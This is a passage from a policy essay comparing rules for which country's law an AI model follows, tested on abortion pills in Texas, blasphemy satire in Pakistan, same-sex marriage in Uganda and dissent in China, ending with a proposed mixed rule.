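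| Rule | Texas: explain the pills | Texas: order the pills | Pakistan: write satire | Pakistani in London: write satire | Uganda: is same-sex marriage wrong? | China: essay against one-party rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local law | Explains | Probably declines | Declines | Writes | Leans toward yes | Declines |
| Home law | Explains | Orders | Writes | Writes | Says couples may choose it | Writes |
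| Strictest law | Explains | Declines | Declines | Declines | Leans toward yes | Declines |
| Democratic law | Explains | Probably declines | Writes | Writes | Takes no side | Writes |
| Human rights floor | Explains | Depends on why she wants them | Writes | Writes | Leans toward yes | Writes |
| Report only | Explains | Rule gives no answer | Writes | Writes | Takes no side | Writes |

### Explaining abortion pills and ordering them

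The AI can explain that mifepristone blocks a hormone the pregnancy needs and that misoprostol makes the uterus contract. It can also pass on the medical limits reported in Texas Public Radio's *AG Ken Paxton sues more out-of-state providers for allegedly shipping abortion pills* (2026). The World Health Organization considers self-managed abortion safe in the first 12 weeks, while the FDA has approved mifepristone only before ten weeks. Texas law doesn't prevent this, because the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 7*, which lets private citizens sue suppliers, exempts speech that the First Amendment protects.

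Ordering the pills is harder to classify. House Bill 7 forbids people to "mail, transport, deliver, prescribe, or provide" them to anyone in Texas, but it doesn't mention ordering. A lawsuit filed in Houston in October 2026 may test whether the ban covers it. Draeger-Mazer (2026), in *Texas woman sues anti-abortion group for ordering abortion pill*, reports that a woman using the name Maria Puerto is suing four members of Students for Life, a group that lobbied for the law. She alleges that they ordered pills on their phones outside Space Center Houston. Her lawyer argues that moving the drugs within the state breaks the law.

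None of the four was pregnant, according to the suit. House Bill 7 exempts a pregnant woman's own conduct, but the Texas Legislature did not specify whether the exemption covers an assistant acting for her. It also exempted search engines and internet service providers but did not mention AI. An agent following local law would probably decline, because a court could order its developer to pay at least $100,000 for each violation.

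O'Keefe and his co-authors suggest that an agent unsure of the law might predict how a court would rule, as federal judges do when a state's law is unclear. They add that the agent must not count on bribing the judge or hiding evidence. In Texas, the agent would have little basis for a prediction because House Bill 7 took effect only in December 2025.

The agent orders the pills under home law, because California allows it. But home law includes federal law, which is less settled. On May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court preserved access to mifepristone by mail while Louisiana's challenge continues (CBS News, *Supreme Court upholds mail access to abortion pill mifepristone for now*). A federal appeals court took up the case again that September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court hears arguments in case on access to mail-order abortion*, 2026).

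Justice Clarence Thomas dissented from the May order, writing that mailing the pills violates the Comstock Act, a nineteenth-century federal law that has long gone unenforced (WTOP News, *Supreme Court preserves access to widely used abortion pill*, 2026). If the AI treated his reading as the strictest applicable law, it would refuse to have pills mailed even to a woman in San Francisco.

Under a human rights floor, the agent has to know why the user wants an abortion, because the Committee requires access in some cases, such as rape, but leaves states more freedom in others. The agent would have to ask the user whether she had been raped and rely on her answer.

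Choosing a jurisdiction also doesn't settle who is really placing the order. The Los Angeles Times' *California doctor sent abortion pills to Texas woman* (2026) describes a suit against a California doctor in which a Texas man claims that his girlfriend's estranged husband ordered the pills and pressured her to take them. An agent needs to guard against orders like this in California as much as in Texas.

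### Satire in Karachi and London

Under the local-law rule, the AI's answer depends on where each user is. It declines in Karachi and writes the sketch in London, since Parliament abolished the offense of blasphemy in England and Wales in 2008. Under the strictest-law rule, it refuses both users, because Section 4 of Pakistan's Penal Code applies the code to offenses that Pakistani citizens commit abroad. It could still write the sketch for the Londoner's English neighbor.

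To treat the two neighbors differently, the AI would need to know that one of them is Pakistani. If she doesn't say so, the AI could only guess from her name or her use of Urdu, and would then turn away Londoners who have never held a Pakistani passport. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a similar danger in their workshop report. An AI trained on data showing that men commit more violent crime might refuse a man something it would do for a woman, which could create problems under discrimination law.

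Democratic law and the human rights floor both let the AI write the sketch in Karachi, but they would differ on a sketch mocking Jesus in Warsaw. Poland's penal code, which its elected parliament passed in 1997, makes it a crime to offend religious feelings by publicly insulting an object of worship. An AI that defers only to democratic law would obey that statute, while one with a human rights floor would probably disregard it, given the Committee's position on blasphemy.

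An AI could also draft the sketch for the user in Karachi and warn her that the law carries the death penalty, but refuse to post it on Facebook for her. Even a private draft could fall under Section 295-C, but a public post is much more likely to reach someone who will complain to the police.

### Same-sex marriage in Uganda

Uganda's constitution has banned same-sex marriage since 2005, so an AI following local law would tell the user there is good reason to think same-sex marriage is wrong. An AI following home law would say that same-sex couples may rightly choose to marry, as they can in California. Under either rule, the AI would answer the user's moral question with a government's position.

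The human rights floor gives the strangest result. The Committee's decisions conflict with Uganda's ban on promoting homosexuality, but since *Joslin* they have let states reserve marriage for opposite-sex couples. An AI with this floor would write a Ugandan student a speech in favor of same-sex marriage, but would lean against same-sex marriage if he asked for its own view. The Covenant limits what governments may do to people, but it wasn't written to identify which of the remaining laws are morally right.

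Under the democratic-law rule, the AI takes no side on whether same-sex marriage is wrong, because V-Dem classes Uganda as an electoral autocracy. If Ugandan elections became free and a new parliament re-enacted the ban, the AI would start telling people that same-sex marriage is wrong.

Much of this disagreement disappears if a developer separates the moral question from the others, because the AI can answer those without deciding whether same-sex marriage is wrong. It can tell the student that the constitution forbids same-sex marriage and that promoting homosexuality is a crime. If he asks it to book a wedding in Cape Town, it can explain that South African law allows the marriage and that he may face prosecution when he comes home.

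### An essay against one-party rule

Only local law and strictest law stop the AI from writing the essay for the user in China, and in practice local law might not. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so someone using one there has probably connected through a VPN. If her traffic appears to come from Singapore, an AI following local law will write the essay unless she says she is in China.

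Home law would produce the opposite result if the developer were Chinese. Under this rule, DeepSeek's model would follow Chinese law and refuse to write the essay for a student in Ohio. An American developer that defends home law as a way to protect free speech has to accept that Chinese developers could use the same rule to export censorship.

The user in China needs a warning whichever rule the AI follows. In 2009 a Beijing court sentenced Liu Xiaobo to eleven years in prison for inciting subversion, relying on essays he had published online and a manifesto he had helped write. An AI could summarize the arguments against one-party rule instead of writing an essay ready to publish. That might reduce her risk, though a prosecutor who found the conversation on her phone might not care.

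### How well the rules work

Home law is the easiest rule to apply, because a developer knows where its own office is. Local law requires knowing a location, which a VPN can disguise, and strictest law may also require knowing the user's citizenship. Location is often easier to establish for acts than for speech, since an agent can't send a package without an address. The model also has to know the law. According to the workshop report, tests of AI legal reasoning depend on the jurisdiction, so a model that does well on Texas statutes may still misread Ugandan ones. Democratic law and the human rights floor also require the model to judge elections or treaty decisions.

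The report-only rule is best at treating similar users alike, because the AI gives everyone the same moral answer and varies only what it tells them about the law. Under the local-law rule, two neighbors get the same answer until one of them travels somewhere with different laws. The home-law rule treats all of one company's users alike, but a Texan would get a different answer from DeepSeek than from ChatGPT.

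Governments can exploit some of the rules by passing laws. If AI defers to local law, a parliament can get it to call something immoral by banning it. A reader commenting on *Law-Following AI 3*, an essay in an online series, wrote that an AI that obeyed local law in the 1940s would have handed Jews over to the Nazis.

The strictest-law rule is even easier to exploit, because a single restrictive government can override all the permissive ones. By its terms, Hong Kong's 2020 national security law covers offenses against the territory by anyone, anywhere in the world. Under this rule, it could stop an AI from writing a pro-independence essay for someone in Chicago. Texas legislators also wrote House Bill 7 to prevail over other states' laws. It voids contract terms that choose another state's law and bars defendants from relying on shield laws unless the Texas constitution or federal law requires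 the court to apply them.

Democratic law stops autocrats, but not elected majorities, from doing this. The human rights floor blocks most political censorship but still lets a legislature change the AI's view of marriage. Home law gives the power to the few governments whose countries have large AI companies. Judges could also have too much influence. O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that one federal judge could change how every law-following agent interprets the law, and suggest that randomly chosen panels hear such disputes first.

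An AI that obeys every applicable law can also enforce laws that officials no longer enforce. The workshop report observes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. A widely used AI could impose the Comstock Act or a forgotten blasphemy statute on millions of people without any prosecutor deciding to revive it.

When an AI follows a restriction by mistake, the user loses help she could lawfully have had. When it ignores one by mistake, who faces the consequences depends on the country. In Texas, suppliers and perhaps the developer face them, because House Bill 7 protects patients from suits. Texas's next attorney general, Nathan Johnson, has called challenges to other states' shield laws "judicially absurd," according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas drops abortion pill lawsuits against out-of-state medical providers* (2026). But private citizens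 have six years to sue under House Bill 7.

In Pakistan, Uganda and China, the user bears most of the risk. Home law is therefore most dangerous for the people who had no say in choosing it, unless the AI warns them.

A government can also block the whole service. Pakistan blocked YouTube from 2012 to 2016 over a film that insulted Muhammad, and blocked Wikipedia for a few days in 2023 over content it considered blasphemous. Local law gives a developer the best chance of staying in such a country. Strictest law would also satisfy Pakistan, but it would restrict the service for users elsewhere more than their own governments require.

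### A mixed rule

None of the six rules does well on all of these tests, largely because each applies one standard to very different kinds of behavior. A developer could use separate standards instead:

- Information: the AI tells the user about the relevant laws and the risk of breaking them.
- Acts: it follows the law of the place where the act will take effect, but never helps with grave abuses such as the persecution of a minority.
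- Content: it withholds material only if a law in the user's country binds the developer and meets the Covenant's conditions for restricting speech. It also tells the user what kind of material it has left out.
- Moral answers: it doesn't count any country's law as a reason.

In Texas, the AI would explain how the pills work and tell the user about lawful alternatives in other states, but it would decline to have the pills sent to her home. It would write the satire in both Karachi and London, and the essay in China, warning users who could face prison or worse. In Uganda, it would describe the law and set out the arguments about same-sex marriage without taking a side.

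Under the content standard, the AI would still withhold some information. For example, British law gives people who report a rape lifelong anonymity, and the Covenant allows restrictions that protect other people's rights. The AI would therefore keep such a person's name from users in Britain and tell them it had left out a name for legal reasons.

The best argument against the mixed rule is its effect on people who will never ask for satire, such as a woman in Karachi who uses the chatbot to study chemistry and ask about her daughter's asthma. If Pakistan blocks the chatbot because the developer insists on letting it write blasphemous sketches, she loses that help for the sake of a freedom that few people around her would dare to use. A developer that followed local law and openly marked what it left out might keep the service running and keep some users out of prison.

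She could also object that the rule is biased toward the United States. Under it, the agent disregards Pakistan's blasphemy law because it falls short of the Committee's standards, but obeys the Texas ban on supplying pills even when the user became pregnant through rape, a case in which the Committee requires access to abortion. This may look to her like an American company obeying the government that can most easily take its money. The developer could remove the inconsistency by applying the Covenant to acts as well, but its agent would then have to question women about rape, and the company would have to be ready to pay damages in Texas.

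The boundary between acts and content is also hard to maintain. An agent could fill in the order form for the pills and leave the user to press the last button. A developer could allow this by classifying it as writing or forbid it by classifying it as acting. Uganda's ban on promotion raises the opposite problem, since the government treats speech itself as a harmful act. With four standards to choose from, a company could pick whichever category gave the result it wanted. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see how developers choose a jurisdiction and a body of law. Publishing worked examples of borderline cases would also help outsiders see how developers decide, though developers would still have discretion.

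The argument about losing the service is strong, but a developer that accepts it may find it hard to withhold only satire. Pakistan's penal code also punishes Ahmadis who call themselves Muslims. A chatbot that withheld everything Pakistani law forbids would have to refuse to help an Ahmadi woman describe her faith as Islam. The developer would then have to decide how many such users it was willing to turn away to keep serving everyone else. The argument supports a more flexible content standard, perhaps one that withholds some material the Covenant protects when the alternative is a nationwide block, but it doesn't support changing the AI's moral answers.
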